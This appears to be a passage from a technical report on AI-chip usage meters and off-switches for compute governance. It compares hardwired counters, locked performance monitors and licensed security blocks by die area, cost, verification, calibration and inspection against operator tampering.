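|---|---|---|
| Arm's configurable monitors | No | No |
| Arm's four Activity Monitors | Yes | No |
| Intel's fixed-function counters | Yes | No |
| Ibex's event counters | Yes | No |
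| Intel On Demand's meter | Yes for the host; possibly not in the circuit | Yes, according to the documentation |

Arm designs processor cores that other companies build into chips such as NVIDIA's Grace. On Grace, an engineer chooses what a configurable monitor counts by giving the perf tool an event number, such as 80C0 for one class of floating-point operations. The Activity Monitors instead include four 64-bit counters whose events are fixed by Arm's architecture. *Activity Monitors Unit (AMU) extension in AArch64 Linux* (Voinescu, 2019) lists these events as the core's clock cycles, ticks of a constant system clock, instructions completed, and cycles spent waiting for memory.

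The first two of these show how a meter could measure clock speed without the occasional samples that the Aachen team relied on. If the constant clock runs at 100 MHz and its counter rises by 10^9 while the core's counter rises by 1.98 × 10^10, the core averaged 1.98 GHz. Both counters stop while the core sleeps, so this average covers only the time it was awake.

The Activity Monitors are fixed but not protected, because an operator can clear them by switching off the power, which causes a cold reset. They also depend on firmware to turn them on, give the operating system access to them, and save and restore their values whenever a core powers down. If the firmware never turns them on, they read zero, as they would on a core that had done nothing. Linux blocks ordinary programs and virtual machines from reading them because the counts might reveal what other software is doing. Voinescu gives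 a second reason for blocking ordinary programs, which is that the counters are meant for managing the system.

Intel processors have had fixed-function counters since the Core 2. Ivy Bridge processors have three, each of which can measure only one event, according to *Intel® IvyBridge*, part of the manual for the performance-measurement tool LIKWID. One counts completed instructions, and the other two count cycles, one at the core's speed and one at a reference speed. A configuration register controls whether a counter includes the operating system's work, and privileged software can turn the counters off or write new values into them. An administrator can therefore lower the count even though the event is fixed.

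Ibex, a small open-source RISC-V core, permanently connects each event to its counter, according to Ibex's *Performance Counters*. The RISC-V standard provides a selector register for each counter. Ibex keeps these registers but ties each one to a constant, so software can see which event a counter counts but can't change it. However, Ibex also implements the standard pause register, so software with enough privilege can stop any counter. Its event counters are 40 bits wide by default, which is sensible for tuning a small processor, but a 40-bit meter running at AI-chip speeds would overflow in only nine minutes.

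Intel On Demand is the closest of these to a complete usage meter. It lets customers buy a licence to activate extra features on some Xeon server processors. An Intel engineer describes its meter as a way to support Intel's consumption-based pricing by reading how much a customer uses those features (Box, 2022).

The meter outputs a "meter certificate", whose layout Intel (2022) has published. It contains the processor's identification number, a counter for each feature, and a reference counter, which never decreases and records how long the processor has had power. The counters measure time, by default in seconds, so a 32-bit counter can run for about 136 years. The reference counter helps explain gaps. If two certificates are issued 30 days (2.6 million seconds) apart but the reference counter rises by only 2 million seconds, the processor was without power for about a week. A recipient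 could check this against the data centre's records.

The host can't falsify the certificate without detection if attestation is enabled. The processor calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the memory region that holds the certificate and can sign it on request. The recipient calculates the same hash from the certificate the host delivered, and a mismatch shows that someone altered it. The Linux kernel documentation (2022) lists the meter certificate as read-only to the host. *Add current meter support* (Box, 2024) later added a way to view the live counters, which suggests that the stored certificate can lag behind them. Intel's interface includes a setting for the metering update period, but if an operator could lengthen that period, more usage might go unrecorded in a power cut.

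Intel doesn't say whether a circuit or firmware counts the events, and the certificate has a version number to distinguish different sets of counters. So Intel may be able to change which events are counted, although the host can't. The meter also counts time, not arithmetic. Even so, Intel has publicly documented a meter that combines a chip's identity, a rising total and attestation, which is most of what a regulator would need.

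### Counters that can stop the chip

A counter that only reports can be wrong or missing without affecting the chip, so someone has to notice and act. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" among a chip's ordinary circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Every block performs some small task that the chip can't do without. For example, it might direct data to the left if the first bit of its address is 0 and to the right if it is 1. The block does this only while it has an allowance left:

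1. When the power comes on, the allowance is zero, so the block refuses to do its task.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number, and the chip sends it to the regulator or other authoriser, probably through the owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit, then adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
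5. Each operation subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops.

An owner could reuse an old licence only if a block generated the same nonce again. Petrie estimates the chance that a new nonce matches an already licensed one at about 10^-25, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. For greater variety, he would give some blocks a different kind of nonce, made from the block's identity and a count of used licences. The count would be stored in antifuses, which form a permanent electrical connection when written. Five years of daily licences would need about 2,000 antifuses. Writing to them requires a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to disable that source.

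Each block keeps its own allowance, so the blocks don't need a chip-wide total. If a block performs one operation per cycle at 1.98 GHz, a day's allowance is about 1.7 × 10^14 operations, which fits in 48 bits. But a block that directs data counts data packets, not FLOP, and some blocks will be busier than others. The chip begins to fail when its busiest blocks run out, so an authoriser would have to set the allowance high enough for the heaviest legitimate use. Per-block allowances therefore suit an off-switch, but they are too imprecise to check a training run against a threshold.

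Petrie would use many blocks to resist physical attacks, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. To make this harder, he would place the security transistors right next to the transistors they control. Each block could also keep several copies of its allowance, so that changing one wouldn't be enough. An operator might still run programs that avoid the blocks, so designers have to make sure that every useful route through the chip passes through several of them.

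A counter that only reports use must keep its total through a power cut, or the evidence is lost. Petrie's counters can stop the chip, so they need only ordinary memory: a power cut sets their allowances to zero, and the chip can't work again until it gets new licences. Petrie even suggests that a block should clear its allowance when it detects someone disturbing the voltage. A reporting counter that cleared its total in response would erase the evidence for the attacker.

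A chip still works normally after someone disconnects its reporting counter, but it can no longer do the task a security block handled once that block is cut out.

Because the blocks can stop the chip, a design fault in them could cut off paying customers, and if every copy of the signing keys were destroyed, the chips would be permanently useless. Petrie would keep encrypted backups of the keys in several places and issue licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop the chips immediately. However, generous licences could let an owner save up allowances for later. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a tamper-resistant clock on the chip so that licences can expire on a set date.

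A reporting chip also holds a private signing key that an attacker might extract, while Petrie's main design stores only a public key, so the chip has no secret to steal. He suggests that future blocks could combine control with reporting by signing a log of the computations they allowed. That would require a private key on the chip, so the design would lose this advantage.

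## Estimating die area and design cost

Hardwired counters need extra silicon on every chip, while a locked monitor uses silicon that is already there. The difference is small by a rough transistor count, but that count leaves out wiring, power and engineering time, which are harder to estimate and probably cost more.

### Counting transistors

Each bit of a counter needs a storage cell and a small piece of the adder that increases the total. If each takes about 30 transistors, a 64-bit counter needs:

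64 × (30 + 30) = 3,840, or about 4,000 transistors

The two 30s are assumptions, and probably a little high. Suppose the designers put five counters in each of the H100's 132 processor blocks, one for each quantity on O'Gara and colleagues' list. They also build every counter three times, so that if one copy fails or someone tampers with it, the meter can trust the two that agree:

132 × 5 × 3 × 4,000 = 7.9 million transistors

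The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the 1,980 counters would take up 0.01% of them. If each counter needed ten times as many transistors as estimated, the share would still be 0.1%. Designers could also use fewer counters, because the circuits that handle memory traffic and data leaving the chip are outside the processor blocks.

Small local counters that send pulses to a central total would need even fewer transistors. An 8-bit counter takes about 480 transistors, so 1,980 of them take about 950,000. Fifteen central 80-bit counters add 72,000, for a total of about 1 million, not counting the adder that combines the pulses.

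IBM used a similar division in the chip for its Blue Gene/P supercomputer, which has 256 counters of 64 bits each. *Next-Generation Performance Counters* (Salapura, Ganesan and colleagues, 2007) explains that each counter keeps its lowest 12 bits in fast registers and the other 52 in dense memory. The 12 bits overflow at most once every 4,096 cycles, so one shared adder has 16 cycles to update each of the 256 memory entries. With six transistors per memory bit, this design needs roughly a quarter as many transistors as 256 full counters. The drawback for a usage meter is that the memory needs a circuit to write new values into it, and the previous section's design deliberately left out such write paths.

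### The cost of cryptography

Petrie's off-switch needs about fifty times as many transistors as the 1,980 counters. Each security block uses up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of an H100's total. Nearly all of these transistors are for checking licence signatures. A compact circuit for this has about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors at four per gate, while one published random number generator needs only 70.

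A meter that only reports can share one signing circuit across the whole chip, so it avoids most of this area. If that circuit were about as large as one of Petrie's blocks, it would take up 0.00005% of the chip. On AI chips that already support attestation, the meter could use the existing signing circuit.

For a variant of the block that uses secret-key encryption, Petrie gives the area of an AES-256 circuit as 20 square micrometres on a 40 nm manufacturing process. The circuit has to hold a 128-bit block of data and a 256-bit key, which leaves about 0.05 square micrometres per bit. That is a fraction of the size of the smallest memory cells of that generation, so the true area must be much larger and the figure should not be reused.

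### Counters designed for an AI accelerator

The transistor estimates above come from arithmetic, not a circuit design. In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) designed counters for an AI accelerator and put them through synthesis, in which software turns a circuit description into logic cells for a particular manufacturing process, here 28 nm.

Their counters help detect attacks that flip individual bits in a model's stored weights. The counters collect statistics on each layer's output, such as the number of zeros, and a small neural network on the chip, called the checking engine, checks these statistics for signs of an attack. The counters aren't hardwired, because trusted firmware can set which of them run. The table shows the results for accelerators sized for four image-recognition models.

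| Model | Accelerator, estimated (mm²) | Counter block (mm²) | Checking engine (mm²) | Added area | Added energy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.27 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 3.5% | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 3.39 | 0.088 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 9.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.52 | 0.112 | 0.043 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 11.9% |
| VGG-16 | 6.78 | 0.217 | 0.043 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 9.3% |

Rahaman and colleagues warn that the accelerator areas are scaled estimates, so the percentages depend on the scaling method. They started from Eyeriss, a research chip of 12.25 mm² made on a 65 nm process, and assumed that its area would shrink with the square of the feature size:

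12.25 × (28 / 65)² = 2.27 mm²

They then increased this figure for models that need more arithmetic. Real chips usually shrink less than this estimate assumes. If Eyeriss shrank only to a quarter of its size, it would occupy 3.06 mm², and the added area for AlexNet would fall from 3.5% to 2.6%.

The counter block gives a rough check on the 4,000-transistor figure. A 28 nm process fits very roughly 10 million logic transistors in a square millimetre, so the smallest block, at 0.037 mm², would have about 370,000. If it held 20 counters, the number Rahaman and colleagues recommend, each would account for about 18,500 transistors, including its share of the control logic, memory and statistics circuits. A bare counter should need far fewer. Even at 18,500 each, the 1,980 counters would use less than 0.05% of an H100's transistors.

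Rahaman and colleagues propose protecting the checking engine by building it three times, which would add 0.086 mm². On the AlexNet accelerator, this would raise the added area from 3.5% to 7.3%, although they describe such protection as essentially free.

If a usage meter also caused this delay, the delay would matter more than the added area. Making up for a 10% delay in a training run on 20,000 chips would take 2,000 more chips. Rahaman and colleagues cut the delay to about 6% by using only 20 counters. A busy-cycle counter that reads a copy of the signal should cause almost no delay.

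### What configurable monitors cost

Researchers have also measured the size of configurable monitors on open processor designs, mostly using FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. A design's size on an FPGA is the number of logic cells and one-bit registers it uses. These counts don't convert directly into transistors, but they show how much a monitor adds to a processor.

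Jiménez Arribas, Martínez Hellín and colleagues (2024) made the cleanest comparison by building the same RISC-V space processor with and without its synchronous hardware performance monitor. The monitor increased the number of logic cells from 4,817 to 6,498 (35%) and the number of registers from 4,246 to 5,347 (26%). The paper gives the increases as 2.65% and 0.85%, but those are percentages of the whole FPGA's capacity, most of which the processor doesn't use.

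*A Centralized Performance Monitoring Architecture for Heterogeneous Multicore SoCs* (Jafri, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for two more monitors on a platform with four CVA6 cores. One is the counter block built into each core, and the other is a central monitor that has its own small processor and can combine events from the cores, the cache and the memory. The table converts the paper's percentages into approximate cell counts.

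| Monitor | Logic cells | Registers | Logic cells compared with one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space processor's monitor | 1,681 | 1,101 | 35% |
| CVA6's built-in counters | about 390 | about 550 | 0.7% |
| Central monitor for four cores | about 34,700 | about 9,100 | 63% |

The percentages vary widely, partly because the processors differ so much in size. A CVA6 core has more than eleven times as many logic cells as the space processor, so the same monitor would add a much smaller percentage to it.

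The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much extra logic flexibility requires. On an FPGA, a bare 64-bit counter needs about 64 logic cells and 64 registers. The space processor's monitor added 1,101 registers, enough for at most 17 such counters, whose adders would need about 1,100 logic cells. At least a third of the logic it added must therefore do something else, such as selecting events or letting software read and write the counters. Jafri and colleagues' central monitor can have at most 32 counters, and its counter bank takes up about 16,300 logic cells, or at least 510 per counter, about eight times as many as a bare one. These counters can also do arithmetic on the events they receive, which a usage meter doesn't need. Measuring the extra logic properly would require building the same counters on the same chip in both bare and flexible forms, which neither team did.

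The closest figure for GPUs comes from *IPU* by McDougall, Wadle and colleagues (2023), who designed a small programmable processor that sits beside part of a chip and analyses up to 32 of its signals. On a 7 nm process, it adds less than 1% to the area of the part it monitors, which they expect to measure 3 to 4 mm², so it takes up less than 0.04 mm². It is a poor substitute for a counter because it ignores new data while its program is still processing earlier data.

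### Why a locked monitor isn't free

A locked monitor adds no silicon to a chip that the manufacturer has already sold. This advantage matters little on a new chip, where hardwired counters would take only about 0.01% of the transistors. On a new H100-like chip, the manufacturer could also add four counters per processor block to replace those reserved for the meter, so engineers would lose none. The replacements would take 2.1 million transistors, or 0.003% of the total.

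Both approaches also need protected wiring to the signing circuit and storage that survives a power cut, and a firmware update can't add either to a chip that lacks it. The stored record takes only 352 bits for two copies of an 80-bit total, each with a 64-bit sequence number and a 32-bit checksum. But the most advanced manufacturing processes generally don't offer flash memory on the same die as the logic, so designers may have to put the record on a separate chip and protect the connection between the two.

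Designers can protect the stored record with less extra storage than the live counters need. Rahaman and colleagues mention a standard code that adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets the chip correct one wrong bit or detect two. This increases storage by 12.5%, compared with 200% for two extra copies. The code doesn't suit a live counter, because the chip would have to recalculate the check bits at every count. It also guards only against accidental errors, since an attacker who can rewrite the data can rewrite the check bits too.

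### Wiring, timing and power

Transistor counts don't include wiring. If each of the 1,980 counters sent its 64-bit total to the centre of the chip on parallel wires, the design would need 126,720 wires. If the counters sent pulses instead, it would need 1,980. McDougall and colleagues placed their processor inside the part of the chip it monitors to avoid costly wiring. Salapura and colleagues list wiring, along with area and power, as a reason why most processors of their time had only a few counters. Synthesis results such as BARE-AI's come before engineers lay out the chip, so they don't show how hard it would be to route wires through a crowded tensor core.

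Extra circuits can also slow a chip if they lengthen the slowest path a signal must travel within one clock cycle. Petrie would therefore place his blocks where signals have time to spare. When Jafri and colleagues synthesised a version of their design for a 22 nm process, their monitoring circuits didn't limit the clock speed. The processor part ran at 800 MHz and the rest of the chip at 344 MHz, both much slower than an H100. Because the two clocks differed, events had to pass between them through queues, and in simulations a queue three entries deep was enough to avoid losing any. They don't give an area for this version because the synthesis software merged the blocks, so their separate areas couldn't be recovered.

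The counters appear to need little power. A binary counter changes about two of its bits per count on average, so most of its power goes into sending the clock signal to all 64 cells. If the 1,980 counters used power in proportion to their share of the chip's transistors, they would draw 0.07 watts on an H100 rated at 700 watts. They would probably draw several times that, because their clocks keep running while much of the chip is idle, but the total should still be under a watt. McDougall and colleagues estimate that their much larger circuit draws less than 25 milliwatts, so putting one in each of 132 processor blocks would add less than 3.3 watts. Jiménez Arribas and colleagues estimated that their monitor raised the power use of the FPGA from 104 to 110 milliwatts. When they measured the entire board, the increase was at most 10 milliwatts out of about 2 watts, close to the smallest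 change their instrument could show.

### Engineering effort and lead time

The cost of checking a design depends little on its transistor count. An adapted monitor may need more checking than its small area suggests, because its makers intended it for performance tuning. According to *Hardware Performance Counter Issues*, a web page of counter problems found under Linux, chip designers give the correctness of counters a low priority, and many counters have subtle faults. The newest Intel design on the page dates from 2010, but Jafri and colleagues also find that manufacturers often don't document their counters properly, so outsiders have to work out what the counters do from the Linux code that reads them.

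A manufacturer can't add hardwired counters to finished chips. If it includes them in a chip it is already designing, it pays mainly for engineering time. If it revises an existing design, it also has to buy new masks (the patterns used to print circuits onto silicon), wait months for the factory, and test the chip again. Correcting a counter wired to the wrong signal would require another revision, with the same expense and delay.

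The range of 18 months to 4 years that Ansari cites comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne and co-authors for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It refers to the technical effort that leading firms would need to make on-chip governance secure. The authors expected the hardest part to be making chips reveal or resist physical tampering, and judged that the other missing features would take only moderate effort. So a firm that needed protection against an owner who can open the chip couldn't save much of this time by choosing one kind of counter over the other.

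Under that range, a firm that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and early 2031. Ansari allows four more years for enough chips to reach the field, so the meters would become widespread between 2032 and 2035. A locked monitor without new physical protection could arrive much sooner, since Petrie estimated about six months for a sturdy version of his licensing firmware. CNAS recommends starting with early firmware versions, then adding chips that reveal tampering, and leaving full resistance to tampering for later generations.

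## Verifying the count and its protection

Whoever relies on a usage meter needs to know whether the counter counts correctly, whether anyone can change the total, and whether the chip in the data centre matches the design that engineers checked. Failing any one of these can make the meter useless. Before manufacture, engineers can use the design to prove properties of both the counting and its protection. Afterwards, they can test the counting with known workloads and inspect chips for changes. Tests on a finished chip reveal little about protection, because failed attempts to change the total don't show that every attempt would fail.

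An ordinary test can also miss a counting mistake. In the hardwired design with small local counters, each of the H100's 132 processor blocks sends a pulse to a central circuit after every 256 busy cycles. The circuit needs an adder to count these pulses. If an engineer joins the 132 wires with an OR gate instead, the circuit detects only whether at least one pulse arrived. The count is still exact when one block is working, so a test that exercises one block at a time would not catch the mistake. When all the blocks are working, about one pulse arrives every two cycles on average, and the gate merges any that arrive together. The meter then misses about 22% of the work if the pulses arrive at random times, and more than 99% if the blocks run in step.

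### What to prove

Engineers describe a chip in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what every storage cell will hold in the next clock cycle. They can write the meter's requirements as statements about that code.

**Exact counting.** Let a_i(t) be 1 if the multipliers in block i take in numbers during cycle t, and 0 if they don't. Let w_i(t) be the amount that such a cycle should add, which depends on the number format. Let S(t) be everything the meter has counted so far: the central total, the remainders in the local counters and any pulses still on their way. Then in every cycle:

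S(t+1) = S(t) + sum over all blocks of w_i(t) × a_i(t)

The OR gate breaks this equation the first time two pulses arrive together.

The chip's reported total, R(t), must never decrease, so R(t+1) ≥ R(t). This needs its own proof because a counter that adds correctly can still overflow or restart from an old stored value after a power cut.

**No outside influence.** The obvious wording is that no path leads from anything the operator controls to the counter or its tap. Taken literally, this can't hold, because the operator's program decides when the multipliers are busy. The requirement has to be that the operator can affect the total only by making the multipliers work. Engineers can express this with two copies of the design, A and B. The copies do the same multiplications, but the operator may treat them differently in every other way, with different register writes, resets and signals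 on the test pins. Then:

if a_i(t) is the same in A and B for every block and cycle, then S_A(t) = S_B(t)

If some register could mask the tap, the two copies would do equal work but record different totals. This comparison works only if a_i comes from the multipliers, not the tap.

*RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) describes using the same construction to check whether a processor leaks secrets. There, the two copies hold different secrets, and the engineers look for any difference that an attacker could observe.

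### How a proof works

Model checking is a common form of formal verification in which software checks whether a property of the RTL code holds for every possible sequence of inputs. If a sequence breaks the property, the software returns it as a counterexample, which engineers can replay to find the fault.

A bounded check covers only sequences up to a chosen length, starting from reset. It is much easier to run than a complete proof, but it suits counters badly. Fifty cycles can add at most 200 to a local counter, even in FP8, where each busy cycle adds 4. That is below the 256 needed to send a pulse, so the OR gate would pass a 50-cycle check. An 80-bit total would take years of simulated running to overflow.

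Engineers get around this by induction. They let the software start from any state, not only from reset, and prove that the equation holds for one more cycle. Because the starting state is arbitrary, the result covers the chip's whole life. But "any state" includes impossible ones, such as two copies of a counter that disagree for no reason. These can produce false counterexamples, so engineers have to exclude them by proving that the chip never reaches them.

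Formal checks on counters already exist. YosysHQ's *Verification procedure* describes riscv-formal, a set of checks for RISC-V processor cores that engineers can run bounded or unbounded, depending on the core's complexity. The riscv-formal rules in YosysHQ's *CSR semantics* cover the counters for cycles and completed instructions, and require both to be 64 bits wide even on a 32-bit processor. Privileged software can write to these counters, so the rules are a precedent for proving that a count is correct, but not that it is protected.

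Model checking can find faults that earlier testing missed. *Verifying High-Level Latency-Insensitive Designs with Formal Model Checking* (2021) reports bugs even in hardware designs that their developers believed were already fixed and verified.

A proof covers only the property as written, though, and people can write a property wrongly or forget one. Simulators used for comparison can be wrong too. *VSpector* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a performance counter in XiangShan, an open-source RISC-V processor. When the counter overflows, it should send software an interrupt. The request lasts a single clock cycle, and if software writes to the interrupt register in that cycle, the write takes precedence and the request is lost. The counter's overflow flag stays set, which blocks any further request.

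Engineers often look for such bugs by fuzzing, which runs generated programs on both the design and a simulator and compares the results. Fuzzing couldn't work here because the two standard simulators keep these counters permanently at zero, so they never overflow. Jia and colleagues instead had language models compare the official RISC-V specification with the code, rule by rule. Across XiangShan and CVA6, 148 of the 217 reported violations were real and came from 73 distinct bugs. Of these bugs, 42 were new, and a leading fuzzer found none of the new ones in 24 hours on each processor.

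The team checking a usage meter therefore needs a simulator that actually counts. The hardwired design could have a bug like XiangShan's, because it also relies on one-cycle pulses. A pulse could arrive in the same cycle in which the chip copies the central total to flash.

### Why a fixed circuit is easier to prove

A configurable monitor has far more states to consider. According to Das, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, a modern Intel core has three fixed counters and four programmable ones, which can choose from hundreds of events. If there are 200 events, the programmable counters have:

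200^4 = 1.6 billion possible settings

Testing every combination of 200 events on four counters for one second each would take about 51 years. Verification is easier than exhaustive testing, because model-checking software can treat the selector as one more unknown input, and because the four counters may be independent, which would leave 800 pairs of counter and event to check. But someone still has to write down exactly what each of the 200 events means before anyone can prove that the circuit counts it.

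A locked monitor needs only a few of those events. The hard part is proving that the selection stays fixed, and that proof must also cover the write filter and the firmware.

| What engineers must show | Hardwired counter | Locked monitor |
|---|---|---|
| It counts the right event | Each block's tap is correct | The tap and the selector circuit are correct, and firmware loads the right setting |
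| The operator can't write or pause it | No circuit for doing so exists | The filter blocks every route, including requests that the driver makes through firmware |
| The result stays valid | For every chip made to that design | Until the next firmware release |

The hardwired counter takes less work to verify than an adapted performance monitor. But to show that the tap registers every multiplication, the proof must also cover the tensor core's control circuits, which are much larger than the counter.

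This also affects who can do the checking, because normally only the chip designer has the RTL code. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the design of governance mechanisms so that AI developers can see exactly what the mechanisms do, while keeping the rest of the chip secret. A meter's adders and storage would be easy to publish, but the tensor core's control circuits would be harder, so outsiders might have to take that part of the proof on trust or send an inspector to the designer's premises.

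Proving each part of a system secure may not prove that the whole system is secure. O'Gara and colleagues point to Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploited leaks between system layers that engineers had treated as separate. A proof about RTL code also assumes that the circuit behaves digitally, so it doesn't cover attacks that disturb the voltage.

### What studies of processor counters found

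Most of the evidence on the accuracy of real counters comes from ordinary processors, and the most thorough studies are now old. For *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (2013), Weaver, Terpstra and Moore wrote a program of about 227 million instructions whose correct counts they could work out from its code. They ran it ten times on each of eleven types of x86 processor.

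Few events gave the expected number every time. Most rose by one extra for every hardware interrupt, such as the system timer's regular tick, so the surplus depended on how long the program ran. Processors also counted some instructions twice and missed others. On the Pentium D, one common instruction that changes floating-point settings caused overcounts of up to 2% in some standard benchmarks. On a Core 2, the largest error in a bigger set of benchmarks was an overcount of about 0.6%.

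These errors are small next to the 30% margin that the European Commission allows. The floating-point events were more worrying. For the same program, the event for one class of vector arithmetic gave about 23 million on Sandy Bridge processors and 5.4 million on their successor, Ivy Bridge. Some events counted finished instructions while others counted internal steps or work that the processor later threw away, and the documentation didn't always make clear which. A regulator metering both processors would have received counts in incompatible units from events with similar names.

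Six years later, Das and colleagues ran 21 small test programs on three generations of Intel processors. In one program, a single instruction with a repeat setting stored a byte a million times. The expected count was 1,000,007 instructions, but the counter showed 253.

Most of the apparent error comes from how the hardware defines the count. Weaver and colleagues explain that it counts a repeated instruction once, however many times it repeats. By that definition the program runs 8 instructions, so the count was 245 too high. When Das and colleagues rewrote the program as an ordinary loop, the count was also 245 too high. They traced the surplus to page faults, which happen when a program touches memory that the operating system hasn't set up yet.

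They warn that an attacker can deliberately cause page faults to distort the count. That could defeat software that looks for malware in counter readings, but it wouldn't help someone hide work from a usage meter, because it only raises the total. The repeated instruction is a bigger threat because it can perform a million stores and count as one instruction. This is another reason for a meter to count operations at the multipliers instead of instructions.

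Newer studies mostly report smaller errors for carefully chosen events. *HPCCFA* (2026) separates counts that depend only on the code, such as completed instructions and branches, from those that vary between runs, such as cache misses, and uses only the first kind. Weaver and colleagues' results suggest that on x86 processors, even counts of completed instructions don't always depend only on the code. *CARM Tool* (2026) reports floating-point counts within 0.3% of the expected number after one pass of a test loop, while memory counts were still 1.6% off after 512 passes.

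For GPUs, the best evidence is a test on NVIDIA's H20, a relative of the H100, in *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026). The researchers gave different processor blocks different amounts of work and had the program itself record how many cycles each block ran. The hardware counter's median error was 0.0%, and the largest was 0.2%. Tens of thousands of readings also exactly matched those from NVIDIA's own software, but this is weaker evidence because both tools decoded the same raw data, so a faulty counter would have caused the same error in both. The test did not cover tensor-core cycles, only cycles in which a block was active.

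Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPoint*, describe counters as hard to interpret because of vague specifications, undisclosed designs and noise from multiplexing. Their software checks whether readings are consistent with an expert's model of how the chip works. On Haswell, an Intel design from 2013, mismatches led them to several features that Intel had documented poorly or not at all. An examiner could apply the same idea to a meter by checking its readings against rules that accurate readings must obey, for example that busy tensor-core cycles can't exceed elapsed cycles.

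In its list of MI200 and MI300 counters, AMD puts an asterisk beside those that need further evaluation. Anyone planning to build a locked monitor on one of these counters should check for the asterisk, and should test the counter whether or not it has one.

### Calibrating with known work

Calibration means giving a chip work of known size and comparing the meter's reading with the right answer. Multiplying two 8192 × 8192 matrices by the standard method takes:

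2 × 8192^3 = 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP

At 4,096 (2^12) FLOP per busy FP16 cycle, the busy cycles across an H100's 132 blocks should total 2^28 (268,435,456). On an MI300, AMD's matrix counter should show 2^30 if it counts a fused multiply-add as one operation, and 2^31 if it counts it as two.

The test program has to control how the chip does the multiplication. A matrix size of 8192 is convenient because tiles 256 rows high fit into it exactly 32 times, so padding doesn't add rows. A software library might also use a method that needs fewer multiplications. One step of Strassen's algorithm, the best known of these, replaces eight smaller matrix multiplications with seven, so an accurate meter would read about 12.5% below the expected count.

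One such multiplication takes an H100 only about 1.1 milliseconds at its peak rate. Starting and stopping the measurement adds a small error that matters less in a longer test, so the tester might repeat the multiplication 100,000 times, which takes just under two minutes. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) gives a sensible procedure, which is to run each test 10 times to warm up, then 100 times for the record, and take the median. The paper measured run times, which depend on clock speed, so counts of operations should vary less. The tester should repeat the tests in each number format, because a meter that is right in FP16 can be wrong in FP8.

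To set a tolerance, the tester first measures chips they have reason to trust. Suppose these read 0.3% high on average because of set-up work, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between chips. If readings follow a normal distribution, a band of three standard deviations on either side of the average would flag about 54 healthy chips in a fleet of 20,000. A band of four would flag about one, but would accept anything from 0.1% too low to 0.7% too high.

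The matrix test is precise enough to detect a single dead tap. Losing one of 132 blocks lowers the reading by 0.76%, so a typical chip would go from reading 0.3% too high to about 0.46% too low. The factory can therefore use the test before shipping to check hardwired counters that designers have left out of its test chains.

A digital counter doesn't wear gradually like a mechanical meter, so drift across many chips usually has a shared cause, such as new firmware. It can be invisible on any one chip. If an update lowered every reading by 0.05%, nearly all the chips would still pass. But the average of 20,000 chips is uncertain by only:

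0.1% / √20,000 = 0.0007%

The shift would be about 70 times that. The tester should therefore compare averages by firmware version, production batch and site. A change that appears with a particular firmware version suggests the manufacturer caused it, while a change at only one site suggests the operator did.

A dishonest operator may try to pass the test with a meter that undercounts. If the meter misses a tenth of the work, the operator can bring the reading back to normal by doing a ninth more work during the test. A timed test that keeps the chip close to its peak rate leaves no time for this. Altered firmware could recognise the test and count correctly only during it. Varying the matrix sizes and number formats and mixing the tests into ordinary jobs makes this harder but can't rule it out.

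### Does the chip match the design?

A proof about a design doesn't apply to a chip that the factory made differently. Someone might add a Trojan, a hidden circuit that, for example, blocks the tap when a certain number appears in the data. Calibration would almost never trigger it.

Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of finished chips. He doesn't give a sample size. If a share f of the chips is altered, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − f)^n. The table shows how many chips an inspector needs for a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip.

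| Share of chips altered | Chips to image |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Imaging destroys the chips, so 299 of them would cost about $9 million at an assumed $30,000 each, plus laboratory costs. But a regulator checking a training run doesn't need to find rare alterations, because if 1% of the chips hid all their work, the run's total would be only 1% too low. If an understatement of up to 10% is acceptable, imaging 29 chips is enough. An inspector looking for stolen or resold chips that ignore their licences might care about much smaller shares of altered chips.

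If someone altered the masks, every chip printed from them would carry the change, so inspectors would need to examine only one. Recognising the change is harder. O'Gara and colleagues note that the complexity of modern chips makes it difficult for attackers to find the security features, and for defenders to find Trojans. A hardwired meter of about a million transistors gives inspectors a small area to compare with the approved layout. They would still need to check the rest of the chip, because a Trojan could open a second route into the multipliers that bypasses the tap.

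Imaging reveals less about a locked monitor than about a hardwired counter. It can confirm that the selector and filter circuits match the design, but only attestation can show which firmware the chip runs. For both designs, the inspector, rather than the manufacturer or operator, must choose which chips to examine, and should take some from working data centres because an operator could have altered chips after delivery.

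### When an error turns up late

Eventually someone will find a fault in a meter already installed in thousands of chips. Jia and colleagues point out that manufacturers can usually deal with a fault in a finished processor only by disabling the affected feature, which in this case would leave the chips without a meter.

The recipient can correct the totals for some hardwired faults. If every chip of a certain design misses one block out of 132, the recipient can multiply each total by 132/131, including totals recorded years ago. But the OR gate's losses depend on how often pulses coincided, which nobody recorded, so the recipient could only give a range for the true total. Keeping a separate total for each number format makes more faults correctable, because the recipient can fix one format's weight without changing the others.

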